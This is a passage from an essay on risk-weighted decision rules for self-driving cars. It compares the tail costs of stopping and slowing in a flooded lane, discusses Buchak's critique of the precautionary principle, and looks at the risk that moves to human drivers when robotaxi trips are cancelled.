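In the flooded-lane table, the cost of 20 for stopping is an average that already includes the danger of a rear-end collision. Stopping looks free of disaster because the table lists that cost as constant. If a stop costs $130 and a death $13 million, a death is 2,000,000 on the table's scale. If one stop in a million causes a fatal collision, stopping costs 18 plus a one in a million chance of a further 2,000,000. The expected cost is still 20, but the average over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes rises from 20 to 218.

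If two stops in a million are fatal, the tail average for stopping is 416, slightly above the 401 for slowing, so stopping is no longer the better choice under the cautious rule. Splitting up the cost of the flood in the same way doesn't change the 401, because every flood already falls within the worst 1 per cent. Slowing may also carry a small risk of collision, so the exact crossover is uncertain. Still, a designer who lists the flood separately but includes the collision only in an average will make stopping look safer than it is.

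Once the table includes both dangers, someone may die whatever the car does, so the worst-case rule, like an infinite cost for death, gives no way to choose among the actions.

Buchak raises a similar objection to the strong *precautionary principle*, which requires serious measures against any serious harm that people can't rule out. She points out that every policy carries some risk, including precautions. Her rule still gives some weight to the better outcomes, so it can reject a precaution with large enough drawbacks. For a car, this is an advantage over the worst-case rule, provided the table includes the dangers of stopping.

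Cancelling robotaxi trips also moves some of the risk outside the fleet, because some passengers drive themselves instead. Waymo's data from 170 million driverless miles show its cars to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is the company's own comparison, and it may not hold in heavy rain. If it is roughly right, a passenger who drives after a cancellation on a dry day poses a greater risk than the Waymo would have, and that risk doesn't appear in Waymo's figures.
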